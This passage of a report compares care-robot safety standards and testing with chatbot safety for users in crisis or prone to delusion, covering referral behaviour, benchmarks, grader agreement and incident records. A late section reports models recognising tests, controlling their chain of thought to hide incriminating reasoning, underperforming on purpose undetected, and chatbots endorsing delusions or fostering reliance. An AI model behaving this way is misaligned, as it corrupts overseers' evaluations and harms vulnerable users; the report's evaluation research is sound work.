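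Redesign can also hurt people who already use the product. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) summarises a post by someone who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with one companion over more than a year. After an update made it more distant, the user felt rejected and grieved for it, despite knowing that it was software. Robots have no real equivalent, because users do not grieve when a heavy arm is replaced with a lighter one. This is a single post, but it suggests that companies should make first-tier choices before release, when no one is attached yet.

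### Reminders and time limits

Some laws now require chatbots to remind users that they are not human. In UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius argues that such reminders probably do little for people who knowingly seek out a chatbot. She and a colleague also warn that reminders could deepen the distress of people who are already isolated. They made this case in an opinion paper and did not test it, so the harm is only a plausible worry. The argument that reminders do little is stronger, because people who knowingly seek out a chatbot already know it is not human.

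Time limits are easier to enforce, but it is unclear what the limit should apply to. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* lists earlier designs for digital products, including one that interrupts after 20 minutes to ask whether to continue and another that gradually obscures the screen so that the user can prepare to stop. However, *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a survey of young adults, suggests that session length is a weaker sign of dependence than how often people turn to a chatbot and how their use changes. A one-hour cap would never affect the widower, whose use rose from two evenings a week to seven, but a rule based on changes in frequency might.

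A cap would also restrict many people who don't need one. In Guingrich and Graziano's trial, only 22% of the companion users who answered the follow-up survey had kept using the chatbot after the study. Loneliness fell in the trial by Zhao and colleagues, but that trial tested two weeks without AI, so it can't show that a 30-minute cap would help.

### Limits around an unverified planner

No robot maker can list every path a robot will take across a living room, and the planner that chooses the path may be a learned model that nobody can fully check. Engineers therefore limit the harm the planner can cause. ISO defines safety-related limits on speed and force, which are the highest values a given point on the robot can reach without creating an unacceptable risk. It also defines spaces including the restricted space, which the robot stays inside, and the safeguarded space, where detecting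 a person starts a safety function such as slowing down or changing course. If someone enters the protective stop space, the robot stops.

Simple physics connects speed and space. A robot with speed v, reaction time t and braking deceleration a needs this distance to stop:

d = vt + v²/2a

A robot with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared needs 45 cm to stop from 1 metre per second, but only 16 cm from half that speed. It can therefore bring the resident her coffee as long as it slows down as it approaches her. The component that enforces this needs data on the distance and the speeds, but not on the robot's reason for approaching.

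Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a survey of robots run by learned models, describe a more general version called a safety filter. The learned model proposes each movement, and a separate mechanism permits, changes or withholds it. One type of filter uses a function b that is zero at the edge of the safe region and positive inside it. The filter chooses the command closest to the proposed one that satisfies

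rate of change of b ≥ −κ(b)

where κ(b) falls to zero at the edge. The robot may drift towards the edge, but ever more slowly, so it does not cross. The guarantee requires an accurate model of how commands move the robot, up-to-date sensor readings and at least one safe command at every moment.

To build the same filter for the widower, an engineer would need b to measure how far he is from harm, taking in his mood, beliefs and friendships, and a model of how the next sentence would change them. Nobody has such a measure or such a model. A company can instead set limits outside the conversation itself: minutes per day, use at night, the number of notifications, how long the app keeps memories, and whether the model can buy things or message other people. Ordinary code can enforce each of these limits, and an assessor could check them much like a robot's speed limiter. They are worth having,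 but they would not have stopped the chatbot from agreeing with the widower about the neighbours at a permitted hour.

Enforcing a limit on meaning requires a component that can interpret meaning, in practice another language model. Gao and colleagues describe RoboGuard, a system that does this for robots. A language model isolated from the user's prompts turns general safety rules into precise constraints for the current scene, and formal logic then checks the robot's plan against them. In tests with attackers who did not adapt to the defence, RoboGuard cut the attackers' success rate from 92.3% to 2.3%. But the check is reliable only if the description of the scene is accurate. A chatbot could follow the rule "never discuss methods with a user in crisis" without exception and still fail, because something must first decide that the user is in crisis, and that decision goes wrong at the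 remark about the dog.

A checker for slow harms can take more time than a robot's filter, which must act within a fraction of a second. Dependence develops over weeks, so a separate model could review a month of the widower's conversations overnight and look for mentions of invitations he declined. It would have the history that a message-by-message detector lacks, but it would considerably reduce his privacy.

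Even a perfect filter prevents only a narrow range of problems. Gao and colleagues point out that a robot can obey its force and speed limits and still carry a cup to a destination that an attacker chose. A misdirected cup is usually a nuisance, but most of the harm in a conversation comes from where it leads.

### Restricting the intended use

Robot makers also limit what they have to prove by narrowing the robot's use. ISO's 2019 guidance suggests changing the design to make foreseeable misuse less likely, then setting the intended uses and their limits based on the misuse that remains. The maker can enforce many of these limits physically. If the robot can't handle stairs, a boundary in its internal map can keep it away from them.

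Chatbot companies tend to state such limits in words, such as a notice that the product is no substitute for therapy. Without enforcement, that notice is information for use, the weakest tier, and people don't follow it. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 53 adults who had used AI during a mental health crisis, and 36 of them had turned to ChatGPT, a general assistant. The paper also cites OpenAI's October 2025 estimate that 0.15% of active users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, which amounts to 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users. At that scale, use during a suicidal crisis is foreseeable for any general chatbot, even if its terms of service exclude it.

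A company could enforce a narrower use by building, say, a homework helper that declines all personal conversation. This would probably prevent most emotional dependence, but the helper would also turn away a pupil who writes that she can't go on. Even a narrow product therefore needs a safe response when someone steps outside its limits.

### When stopping is unsafe

For a slow trolley, the safe response is to stop. A machine holding a person in the air may drop them if its power is cut, so it needs another way to reach a safe state, which ISO's guidance allows.

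The machinery standard IEC 60204-1 defines three categories of stop, as Gao and colleagues explain. Category 0 cuts the power immediately, category 1 brings the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts the power, and category 2 brings it to a controlled halt but leaves the power on. Emergency stops generally have to be category 0 or 1, but the standard allows exceptions where keeping the power on prevents further hazards.

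A chatbot can stop in similar ways. It can close the conversation immediately, give a helpline number and then close it, or stop only the dangerous behaviour, such as agreeing that things are hopeless, and keep talking. Closing the conversation is reasonable when a user is merely abusive. When a user is suicidal, closing it prevents another bad reply but leaves the user alone with a danger that may have existed before the conversation began.

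ISO's definition of a safe state mentions only hazards that the machine itself presents, so read literally it would cover the closed chat. This reading misses hazards that arise because a person has come to depend on the machine. Dropping the person it has lifted is the robot's hazard because the robot picked her up. Whether closing the chat is likewise the chatbot's hazard depends on how far the widower has come to rely on it, and after forty nights it probably is.

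At least one developer already has a rule of this kind. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) announced that the two models could end persistently abusive conversations, mainly as a precaution in case the models have welfare. Anthropic directs them not to do so when a user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

### Staying, handing over and alerting someone

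If the chatbot shouldn't leave the conversation, it can refer the user to help. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 17 chatbots from eight companies do this, using 2,550 scripted conversations run in September 2026. A simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, declined each referral up to ten times and then changed the subject to medieval history.

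The chatbots recommended outside help in every conversation, and in 99.7% of conversations they did so in the first reply. They differed widely in how long they persisted when refused. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help through an average of 9.94 refusals out of a maximum of ten, while Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.01. Eight chatbots, nearly half of the total, stopped at the first refusal at least half the time. In all five product lines with two versions to compare, the newer version persisted less, so a good result for one model is weak evidence about its successor.

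However, persistence alone is a poor measure of safety. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most persistent model, asked about the user's safety in only 0.7% of its replies after the change of subject. The four Claude models rarely repeated the referral but asked about safety in nearly every reply while the user was refusing help. Chatbots that dropped the referral sooner also tended to present themselves as the user's source of support (rank correlation −0.80). For someone like the widower, this replaces one hazard with another, because a chatbot that stays with him as his only support deepens his dependence.

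Nepal and colleagues tested the models without the extra instructions and safety layers that consumer apps may add, and the user in their tests repeated stock refusals. They measured what the chatbots wrote rather than whether anyone got help. Ajmani and colleagues' survey comes closer to measuring that. None of the 53 people reported contacting a helpline, even when the chatbot kept recommending it. One respondent grew frustrated with being told to call and went to sleep.

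Yet 60% did something that clinicians would encourage: 22% used a coping technique the chatbot had suggested, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to someone such as a friend or relative. The survey had no comparison group, so some might have done this anyway. Ajmani and colleagues recruited through a mental health charity, only four respondents had been actively suicidal, and people who had died by suicide could not be included. The survey is therefore weak evidence about the most dangerous cases, but reasonable evidence that chatbots need to do more than give a helpline number.

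In interviews, 16 mental health experts suggested smaller steps, such as helping the user name someone who might be supportive or practise what to say. In Nepal and colleagues' audit, chatbots rarely did this. They urged a reluctant user to seek help in 8,818 replies, but asked what was standing in the way in only 173 of them. Companies could train chatbots to ask that question now, though nobody has yet shown that it leads more people to accept help.

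Handing the conversation to a trained person would spare the user from making the call. The main obstacle is staffing. If each of the 1.2 million users in OpenAI's weekly estimate needed twenty minutes, the work would take 400,000 hours a week, or about 10,000 people working full time, many of them at night. Handing over only some conversations would require fewer people. In an experiment by Gao and colleagues, simulated robots asked for help only in unfamiliar or risky situations. The robots performed better than with the next-best methods, and so did the ten people supervising them, who were measured on a separate memory task. But risk in that experiment meant the chance of failing to insert a peg, which is far easier to estimate than the chance that someone will hurt himself.

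Alerting a friend or relative needs fewer staff. Since May 2026, adult ChatGPT users have been able to nominate one person, who has a week to accept. If OpenAI's systems detect a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained reviewers then aim to decide within an hour whether to send the contact a short notice, which includes none of the chat. If the widower had nominated his sister, his prior consent would settle part of the dispute over whether the company may tell her.

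ChatGPT's crisis-contact feature only works if the user has signed up for it. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that the journalist, her editor and several other users had never seen the feature mentioned. A colleague who opened a new account wasn't told about it either, and when she asked, the chatbot at first failed to recognise it. OpenAI told NPR that adoption was good but gave no numbers. Some people at risk want such an option, and participants in focus groups run by a suicide-prevention charity asked for a contact they could set up while thinking clearly. People who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts may be harder to enrol, since they often believe they are a burden. In Ajmani and colleagues' survey, 26% had turned to AI because they didn't want to burden another person.

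An hour is also a long time to wait in a crisis. Under Gao and colleagues' rule, a robot needs a safe way to wait if a human may not arrive in time. A chatbot therefore has to stay and keep talking while the reviewers work, so staying is both an option in itself and a requirement for the other two. All three also depend on someone or something noticing the crisis. If the system misses the remark about the dog, nobody contacts the sister, and the person is protected only by the model's ordinary way of replying.

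### Harm when nothing has broken

In that case, the detector and the model both worked as built. Carmakers had the same problem with driver assistance, where a camera with no fault could mistake a white lorry against a bright sky for open road. Their functional safety standard, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions, so they wrote a second standard, ISO 21448, for harm that occurs without a malfunction. Published in 2022, it covers the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF.

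SOTIF attributes such harm to an incomplete specification or to a system that can't perform well enough in some conditions. A triggering condition, such as low sun, turns either insufficiency into dangerous behaviour. Engineers sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They reduce the risk in the known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The analysis also covers foreseeable misuse by the driver.

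This approach suits chatbots much better than counting broken parts. The chatbot's failure to pick up on the remark about the dog is a performance insufficiency, and the remark's cheerful tone is the triggering condition. The forty pleasant evenings are an insufficiency of specification, because the company specified warm, prompt replies and nothing about the rest of the widower's life. A chatbot company could adopt these terms now, and doing so would at least stop it from treating such cases as glitches.

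The remedies used for automated driving apply less well to chatbots. A carmaker can restrict automated driving to dry motorways, but chatbot users can raise any subject they like. The car can also hand control back to an alert driver. A chatbot that refers a user to a helpline likewise hands the problem back, but a user in crisis may be the person least able to deal with it. Carmakers can compare their accident rate with that of human drivers, but chatbot developers have no equivalent baseline, such as an agreed rate at which friends miss a hint about suicide.

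SOTIF also works best when the system's past mistakes do not affect the triggering conditions. For example, a camera's misjudgement of a low sun does not change the sun's position the next day. But if the chatbot agrees tonight that the neighbours are spying, the widower may come back tomorrow with a stronger suspicion, so the company has to look for dangerous scenarios that its own product helps create.

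## Test methods for the finished product

A hazard analysis predicts what could go wrong and design measures should prevent it, but someone still has to check the finished product. Robot laboratories do this with dummies, ramps and measuring instruments. The nearest equivalent for chatbots is a second language model that simulates a user in distress.

### In the robot laboratory

ISO published its guide to testing care robots, TR 23482-1, in 2020. The tests are optional, and the maker uses the risk assessment to decide which ones the robot needs and may use others instead. The laboratory tests a sample that represents the design, fully assembled and charged, under worst-case operating conditions where applicable. Dummies stand in for people where possible. When a test requires a person, for example to ride on a person carrier, the tester can wear a harness hung from an overhead rail.

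Testers may switch off parts of the robot for a test. In a collision test, for example, they can disconnect the obstacle sensor so that the robot doesn't avoid the collision. They also check for dangerous voltages twice, once on a new robot and once on a robot that has had a lifetime's use.

The guide typically gives a principle, the apparatus and a procedure for each test. Many tests also have a pass/fail criterion, but the contents list shows none for protective stop distance, so the maker presumably has to take the limit from its own risk assessment.

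ISO acknowledges that the methods had not been widely used or evaluated when it published them. Too few laboratories worldwide could run them for a formal round robin, in which several laboratories perform the same test and compare results. The same robot might therefore pass in one laboratory and fail in another, and in 2020 nobody knew how often that would happen.

The guide gives the least detail on the subject closest to chatbots, the reliability of autonomous decisions and actions. Its contents list includes a clause on this, but the only specific test listed there is object identification. The clause takes up about a page, while the tests of whether a moving robot stays upright take up more than ten. A robot could identify every object correctly and still make a bad decision, such as handing a cup of coffee to a sleeping resident.

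### Testing a protective stop

A full public example of a stopping test appears in CEN's *Guidelines for the development and use of safety testing procedures* (2022). CEN is the European Committee for Standardization, and the document, numbered CWA 17835, is a workshop agreement, which has less authority than a standard. The test concerns a mobile robot that drives towards a person standing still:

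1. The tester takes the shortest acceptable gap between robot and person from the risk assessment, and lists the combinations of speed, load, floor and lighting that matter.
2. A cylinder the size of a leg, or of a lying person's torso, goes on a path long enough for the robot to reach its normal speed.
3. The tester switches the robot on an hour ahead, loads it and installs the software it will use in service.
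4. The robot drives towards the cylinder until it stops.
5. The tester measures the gap, for example with a laser meter whose error is below 5%.
6. The tester repeats this at least three times for each combination of conditions.

Suppose the limit is 50 cm and the robot with the coffee stops 62, 58 and 61 cm away. It passes, because even the smallest gap is larger than the limit. (In one place CEN states the rule backwards, so that a robot passes if its largest gap does not exceed the limit. On that wording, a robot that stopped 10 cm from the resident's leg would pass. The rest of the protocol makes the intention clear.)

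The limit has to be larger if the resident might walk towards the robot. CEN suggests adding the distance a person could cover while the robot stops:

S = 1.6 m/s × T

where T is the time from detection to standstill. A robot that reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes from 1 metre per second at 2 metres per second squared needs 0.7 seconds in all, which adds 1.12 metres.

Three runs are enough here because stopping distances vary little under fixed conditions, and because the performance level covers how often the stop fails. They would be too few to show that the stop rarely fails, since by the formula for failure-free trials they rule out only failure rates above 63%. CEN's test checks only that the safety function, as configured, suits the application. A chatbot has no performance level, so its tests have to show both that it responds well and does so reliably.

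CEN calls this approach system-level validation because it tests the complete robot's behaviour in realistic conditions against a criterion set in advance. It groups tests by "skills", such as keeping a safe distance or limiting the range of movement, and the same test applies whatever technology provides the skill. The document covers only mechanical hazards, but the idea would suit chatbots. Their skills might include responding safely to a hint about suicide and letting the user end the conversation. A certifier could then run the same test on a chatbot that relies on a detector and on one that relies on training.

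### A language model in place of the dummy

*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes a detailed test of this kind from Spring Health, a mental health company. The test examines how chatbots respond to users who may be suicidal, and it has four steps.

1. **Profiles.** The test has 100 written characters, 30 each at high, medium and low risk of suicide and ten at none. Each has an age, a history, a degree of isolation and a willingness to talk about suicidal thoughts. Clinicians checked the list.
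2. **Conversations.** A language model plays each character in two separate conversations with the chatbot, of up to 30 turns.
3. **Grading.** Another language model, the judge, answers up to 35 questions about each conversation, with the most serious failings first. It rates whether the chatbot noticed possible risk, asked about it, guided the user to human help, stayed supportive and kept to the limits of an AI. Each rating is best practice, suboptimal, high potential for harm or not relevant.
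4. **Results.** The final report gives the share of conversations with each rating, for each of the five matters.

A character like the widower might be at high risk and reluctant to talk, and mention in the ninth turn that he has found a new home for his dog. If the chatbot congratulates him and moves on, it has missed the risk, and the rubric classes that failure as high potential for harm.

The simulated users needed extra instructions because early versions wrote several grammatical paragraphs at a time, thanked the chatbot profusely and sometimes described their state of mind between asterisks. Belli and colleagues now also tell them to leave if the chatbot has nothing more to offer, and many do so in apparent frustration.

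*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) reports results from an earlier version with ten characters, which produced 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Of the clinicians' ratings, 31% were best practice and 24% were high potential for harm. According to the model judge, the chatbot failed in half of the conversations to establish whether the user was suicidal or unsafe. It shared information about possible suicide methods in only two. The main danger was therefore what the chatbots left out, and a filter for dangerous content would have missed nearly all of it.

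Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that six models generally handled explicit suicide risk better than ambiguous cases in a test by the company mpathic. Fifty clinicians designed the test's 300 role plays, each 10 to 15 turns long. According to GeekWire, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall score, while GPT-5.2 was best at avoiding harm but not always proactive enough. Which chatbot ranks as safest therefore depends on how much a test rewards active help.

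### Scripts and replayed conversations

It is hard to check whether a simulated user says what a suicidal person would say, whereas the cylinder that stands in for a leg in a robot test only needs a leg's size and surface. In Bentley and colleagues' study, clinicians gave the simulated users a median of 4 out of 5 for realism as people with mental health concerns, but 3 for how they communicated.

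A bigger problem is that the simulated users often did not follow their profiles. Each profile specified how openly the character would talk about suicidal thoughts, but the clinicians' impression of that openness matched the profile in only 36.5% of ratings. The hardest case for a chatbot is a user who barely hints at such thoughts, so testers can't yet rely on simulated users to produce worst-case conditions.

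A fixed script gives every model the same input, but the scripted user can't react to the replies. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) gave fifteen models the same 30 messages from a user who slides from odd experiences into psychosis. Even if a chatbot's tenth reply would have persuaded a real person to ring a doctor, the eleventh message stays the same.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) uses real conversations instead. Its 589 stretches of conversation, mostly about 20 messages long, come from logs provided by eighteen people who had suffered delusions and other psychological harm while using chatbots. For each user message, the model under test receives the conversation up to that point and writes the next reply. A judge model checks the reply for behaviours such as endorsing a delusion. The test then discards the reply and moves on to the next user message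 in the original log.

| Source of the user's messages | Reacts to the tested chatbot | Same for every chatbot | Comes from real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with a profile | Yes | No | No |
| Fixed script | No | Yes | No |
| Replayed logs | No | Yes | Yes |

In the original logs, Moore and colleagues found delusional behaviour in 86.2% of the replies they scored for it. The rate was 64.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15.6% for GPT-5.4. Newer or larger models were not always better. Among Anthropic's models, the small Claude Haiku 4.5 showed relationship behaviours, such as romantic affinity, in 13.6% of replies, compared with 27.0% for the larger Claude Opus 4.7.

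The fall from 86.2% overstates the progress. GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies, but when Moore and colleagues reran it on the same conversations, its rate was only 50.3%. They had selected these stretches because the chatbot had behaved badly in them, so a model that behaves badly half the time will have a lower rate when rerun, even if it hasn't improved. The original app may also have given the model instructions or memories that the test lacked.

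Some researchers combine the methods. *AI Psychosis* (2026) builds simulated users from people's old Reddit posts, but cautions that a drop in delusional language is not evidence that anyone's delusion has weakened. VERA-MH and DelusionEval have the same limitation, because they grade the chatbot's words and cannot measure what happens to a person. Robot tests are similarly limited because they use a dummy in place of the resident, but researchers have at least measured how people respond to force.

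### Old conversations and live apps

Robot testers check voltages on a worn robot because insulation ages. A chatbot's software doesn't wear out, but its responses can get worse as a conversation gets longer. When Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages to the history, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm in a user with suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. After forty nights, the widower's history could be many times longer than that.

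VERA-MH starts each conversation with no memory of any other, so it is like testing a robot only when it is new. A certifier could ask for a second round in which the chatbot starts with months of stored conversation. Real histories of that length are hard to share, because Moore and colleagues found it infeasible to reliably remove identifying details from them. Simulated histories would raise the problem of realism again.

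The tested sample may also differ from the product. Most automated tests use a model's API, a connection for programmers, while the public uses an app that can add instructions, filters and memory. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared the API with the app. In 56 conversations of 20 turns, a language model generated the messages of simulated users with conspiracy theories, signs of psychosis or mania, or pseudoscientific ideas, and research assistants pasted these messages into the ChatGPT app by hand.

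With GPT-4o, the app referred users to help 40 times as often as the API did, and its harmful behaviours were about half as intense. With GPT-5, the difference was smaller, and the app behaved somewhat worse than the API. A tester therefore can't correct API results by assuming that the app is always safer.

The timing of referrals to help also differed. In the app, GPT-4o's peaked at the fourth turn and then declined, while GPT-5's increased towards the end of the conversation. Averaging over the conversation hides this difference, which matters because a user whose state is getting worse needs more referrals later.

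Kirgis and colleagues also compared their October 2025 results for GPT-5's API with August results on the same 14 opening messages from SpiralBench, an automated test by their co-author Sam Paech. In August, harmful behaviours outweighed helpful ones roughly tenfold, and by October the ratio had reversed. They take this as a warning that a model can change while its name stays the same. At least part of the reversal may come from an update that OpenAI deployed on October 3 and later described publicly. Whatever the cause, a certificate would have to identify the exact version of the model, not just its name.

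Repeating a test is otherwise easier for chatbots than for robots. Belli and colleagues put the cost of running VERA-MH on one provider's chatbot at about $220, and anyone can download the code. Ten organisations could each run it on the same model in the same week and publish the spread of results, a round robin of the kind robot laboratories lacked in 2020.

### How far graders agree

Two people who read a laser meter will rarely argue about the result. Two clinicians who read a conversation may. Bentley and colleagues had three clinicians rate every conversation and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

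α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Pairs of clinicians disagreed in 229 of 1,350 comparisons, or 16.96%. Given how often they used each rating, chance alone would have produced disagreement in about 72.2%. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.1696/0.722, or about 0.77, which is above the usual threshold of 0.70.

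That is good for a judgement of this kind, but the disagreements were often large. In 27.5% of them, the most common case, one clinician chose "best practice" and another chose "high potential for harm".

The model judge agreed with the clinicians' majority view slightly more than clinicians agreed with each other, with an alpha of 0.81, and it was very consistent when it regraded the same conversations. Despite this overall agreement, it caught only 77% to 85% of the ratings that clinicians considered high potential for harm, depending on which model served as judge.

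Other tests have weaker agreement. On DelusionEval, agreement between the judge and human annotators was 0.566 on a similar scale. Kirgis and colleagues' two human graders correlated at only 0.41 for individual behaviours and 0.52 for broader groups, and each agreed better with the model judge than with the other grader. The graders were research assistants who had to spot eight overlapping behaviours, and Kirgis and colleagues think that more training and clearer categories would help. Breaking the VERA-MH rubric into single questions made both clinicians and models more consistent, which supports this view.

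Agreement among the clinicians does not show that the rubric is right, because graders who share a mistaken idea of what helps a suicidal person would also agree. Spring Health employed all six clinicians and trained them on its own scoring guide, and one of them had helped to write the characters.

### Pass marks and developers' own tests

CEN wants the pass criterion set before the test. VERA-MH reports 20 percentages but has no pass criterion, and Bentley and colleagues warn against using it as a comprehensive certification.

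A certifier could add a criterion, such as no failure to notice suicide risk in any of the 180 conversations with characters at risk. If the judge caught every such failure, a clean result would support a failure rate below about 1.7%. If it caught only 80%, the bound would rise to about 2.1%:

(1 − 0.8p)¹⁸⁰ = 0.05

Both figures depend on the generous assumption that the two conversations with each character are independent. But even a 2% failure rate would be much lower than the imagined detector's 5%, so a test of this size could already be useful. Whether 2% is acceptable is a harder question that nobody has settled.

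Developers set their own criteria. In October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model with the help of more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports a 65% to 80% reduction in unsatisfactory responses. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* gives the company's results by category, which automated graders produced. Compliance with OpenAI's desired behaviour rose from 27% to 92% in conversations with signs of psychosis or mania, from 77% to 91% for suicide and self-harm, and from 50% to 97% for emotional reliance.

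Since GPT-5.1, OpenAI has included mental health and emotional reliance in its standard tests before release. A reply passes if the grading model finds nothing in it that OpenAI's policies disallow. This is less demanding than VERA-MH's best practice, because a reply can comply with the policies and still fail to ask whether the user is safe.

The test conversations are also unusually hard. OpenAI explained in its GPT-5.2 card that it builds such sets around cases its existing models were not yet handling well. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it puts the older model at a disadvantage, much as Moore and colleagues' selection did with GPT-4o. If OpenAI built the October sets in the same way, the rise from 27% to 92% somewhat exaggerates the improvement. For the same reason, the remaining 9% of failures on suicide and self-harm is not a miss rate for ordinary use and can't be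 multiplied by the number of users in crisis to estimate how many the model fails.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes tests that come closer to the remark about the dog. They use conversations about self-harm and violence in which the user's intention can typically be recognized only from the whole conversation. OpenAI reports significant gains. It also tests how the model treats users under 18, including whether it encourages emotional reliance. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories of these tests.

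OpenAI runs its main safety tests without the safeguards it adds around the model, much as robot testers disconnect a sensor before a collision test. It also tests the self-harm conversations a second time with a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. A certifier would want both results, since the first shows how the model behaves when a safeguard fails and the second is closer to what users get.

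OpenAI writes the policy, chooses the conversations and runs the grader. Robot makers also set many of their own limits, but an outside laboratory can repeat their test by putting a cylinder on the floor and measuring the gap. Outsiders would struggle to repeat OpenAI's tests because many of the conversations derive from users' data, which the company has good reason not to publish.

An open test such as VERA-MH solves that problem, but its characters are public and fixed, so a developer could train a model on them. Without an independent check, the developer could also publish only its best run. A certifier could keep the public rubric and write its own secret characters. It would need to replace them regularly, since each test exposes them to the developer's servers.

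### When the model recognises a test

A robot's brakes work the same whether the object ahead is a person's leg or a test cylinder, but a language model may behave differently in a test than in real use. OpenAI calls it "metagaming" when a model reasons about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it, instead of only working on the task. If the model then acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the result, OpenAI calls it "oversight gaming".

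Suppose a chatbot mishandles 10% of real crises. It recognises 80% of test conversations as tests and handles all of those perfectly, but treats the rest as real. The measured failure rate is then

0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 0% = 2%

Running more conversations doesn't help, because it only makes the 2% estimate more precise. Better graders don't help either, because the replies in the test really are good.

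A conversational AI could recognize a test from several clues. Simulated users tend to repeat themselves, according to the clinicians who rated VERA-MH. When Moore and colleagues removed names from real logs, their software inserted fictional full names, sometimes with professional titles, which look odd in a casual chat. Moore and colleagues raise this only as a possibility, and nobody has yet shown how much recognizing a test changes results on suicide or delusion.

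A model that suspects a simulated user is fictional might even give worse replies. Moore and colleagues found that one Qwen model's reasoning often justified harmful replies by treating the conversation as creative writing or role play. In one case, the model reasoned that it shouldn't claim to be sentient in a scientific sense, but that within the story it was alive through the user's love. A model could relax its standards in the same way with a simulated user, and the test would then overstate the danger.

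Developers check whether a model recognizes that it is being tested by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. This method detects recognition only if the model writes it down. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to put incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed the model to evade its monitors in adversarial tests, the model could also underperform on purpose without being detected. OpenAI therefore warns that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

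The other approach is to make tests harder to recognise. Replayed logs and conversations from real use help, as does testing through the ordinary app. OpenAI also built some of its alignment tests after training, so the model could not have learned to recognise those particular tests.

A certifier could check how realistic the test conversations are by mixing them with real ones, used with users' consent, and training a separate program to tell them apart. If the program does no better than chance, the tested model would probably struggle to tell them apart too. If the program sorts nearly all of them correctly, testers can examine the words it relied on to see what to fix.

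## What use after release shows: logs, incidents and court cases

After release, the messages a chatbot receives come from real users, so the model has no test to detect. But a tester knows what each simulated user is supposed to be suffering from and can read every reply, whereas a company running a live service sees only part of its users' lives and usually has no comparison group. Robot makers have the same difficulty, and decades of robot use have produced less evidence than one might expect.

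### A thin record of robot injuries

Winfield and colleagues looked for accidents involving social robots, their term for any robot that works among ordinary people, including care robots. Apart from fatal crashes of partly self-driving cars, they describe one case, in which a security robot bruised a child's leg in a shopping mall. They knew about it because a national newspaper had covered it.

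Factory robots have a longer record, but it has gaps. One US agency counted 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015. Another agency's list of industrial accidents since 1984 included 43 involving robots, 29 of them fatal. Machines usually injure far more people than they kill, so a list in which two thirds of the robot accidents were fatal probably omits most of the injuries.

The figures for surgical robots are better because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports on them. Between 2000 and 2013 it received 10,624 reports, including 8,061 of malfunctions, 1,391 of injuries and 144 of deaths. Surgeons carried out more than 1.75 million robotic procedures in that time, about 12,000 for each reported death. Some of those patients would have died whatever the surgeon used, and some incidents probably went unreported, so this is a poor estimate of how often the robot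 was at fault. No one seems able to calculate even a rough figure like this for care robots, because there is no comparable count of injuries or hours of use. Accident data therefore can't show whether robots certified to ISO 13482 hurt fewer people than uncertified ones.

A Finnish study of 25 severe accidents with industrial robots and similar machines found that only about a fifth happened during undisturbed automatic running. Many happened while someone was dealing with a fault, so testing only normal running would have missed the conditions in which most of the accidents occurred. The equivalent for a companion app might be the evening after an update, when a widower keeps asking why his companion has changed.

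### Investigating a single accident

Winfield and colleagues think that social robots will have more accidents than industrial ones, and that someone should investigate those accidents as rigorously as air crashes. They imagine an elderly woman whose neighbour finds her collapsed on the floor, while the robot that should have called for help wanders about the house. Today her family would depend on the manufacturer's goodwill to learn what happened, and the manufacturer might not know.

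An investigation has to establish what happened, why it happened and what should change. Winfield and colleagues propose a draft framework that combines a process for answering these questions with the technology to support it. Winfield and Marina Jirotka had earlier suggested an "ethical black box", a flight recorder for robots, which would log what the robot sensed and did. Winfield and colleagues first apply the framework to the imagined fall, and they planned to stage mock accidents with real robots next. Staged accidents can show whether a recorder holds enough for investigators to reconstruct events, but not how often such events occur.

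A chatbot service already has part of this recorder, because it usually stores the conversation. An investigator would also need the exact model version, the hidden instructions and memories that the app supplied that night, the crisis detector's score for each message, and a record of any safeguard that was triggered. Without these, the log shows that the chatbot congratulated the widower on finding a new home for his dog, but not whether the detector scored his remark near zero or just below its threshold. A score just below the threshold might call for lowering it, while a score near zero suggests a gap in the training data.

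Most investigations in aviation and healthcare concern minor incidents and near misses. The English health service receives over two million reports of safety incidents a year, of which about 50,000 involve moderate to severe harm. A chatbot company could likewise learn from cases where its detector missed a hint but no harm followed. For example, the detector has failed if it misses the widower's remark about the dog, even if he then happens to ring his sister and stays safe.

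Aviation also protects the information that investigators of major accidents gather. Others may not use it to punish individuals or pursue legal claims, which makes people more willing to talk. The most thorough investigations of chatbots so far have come from lawsuits, where everyone involved has a reason to be careful about what they admit.

### Counting users in distress

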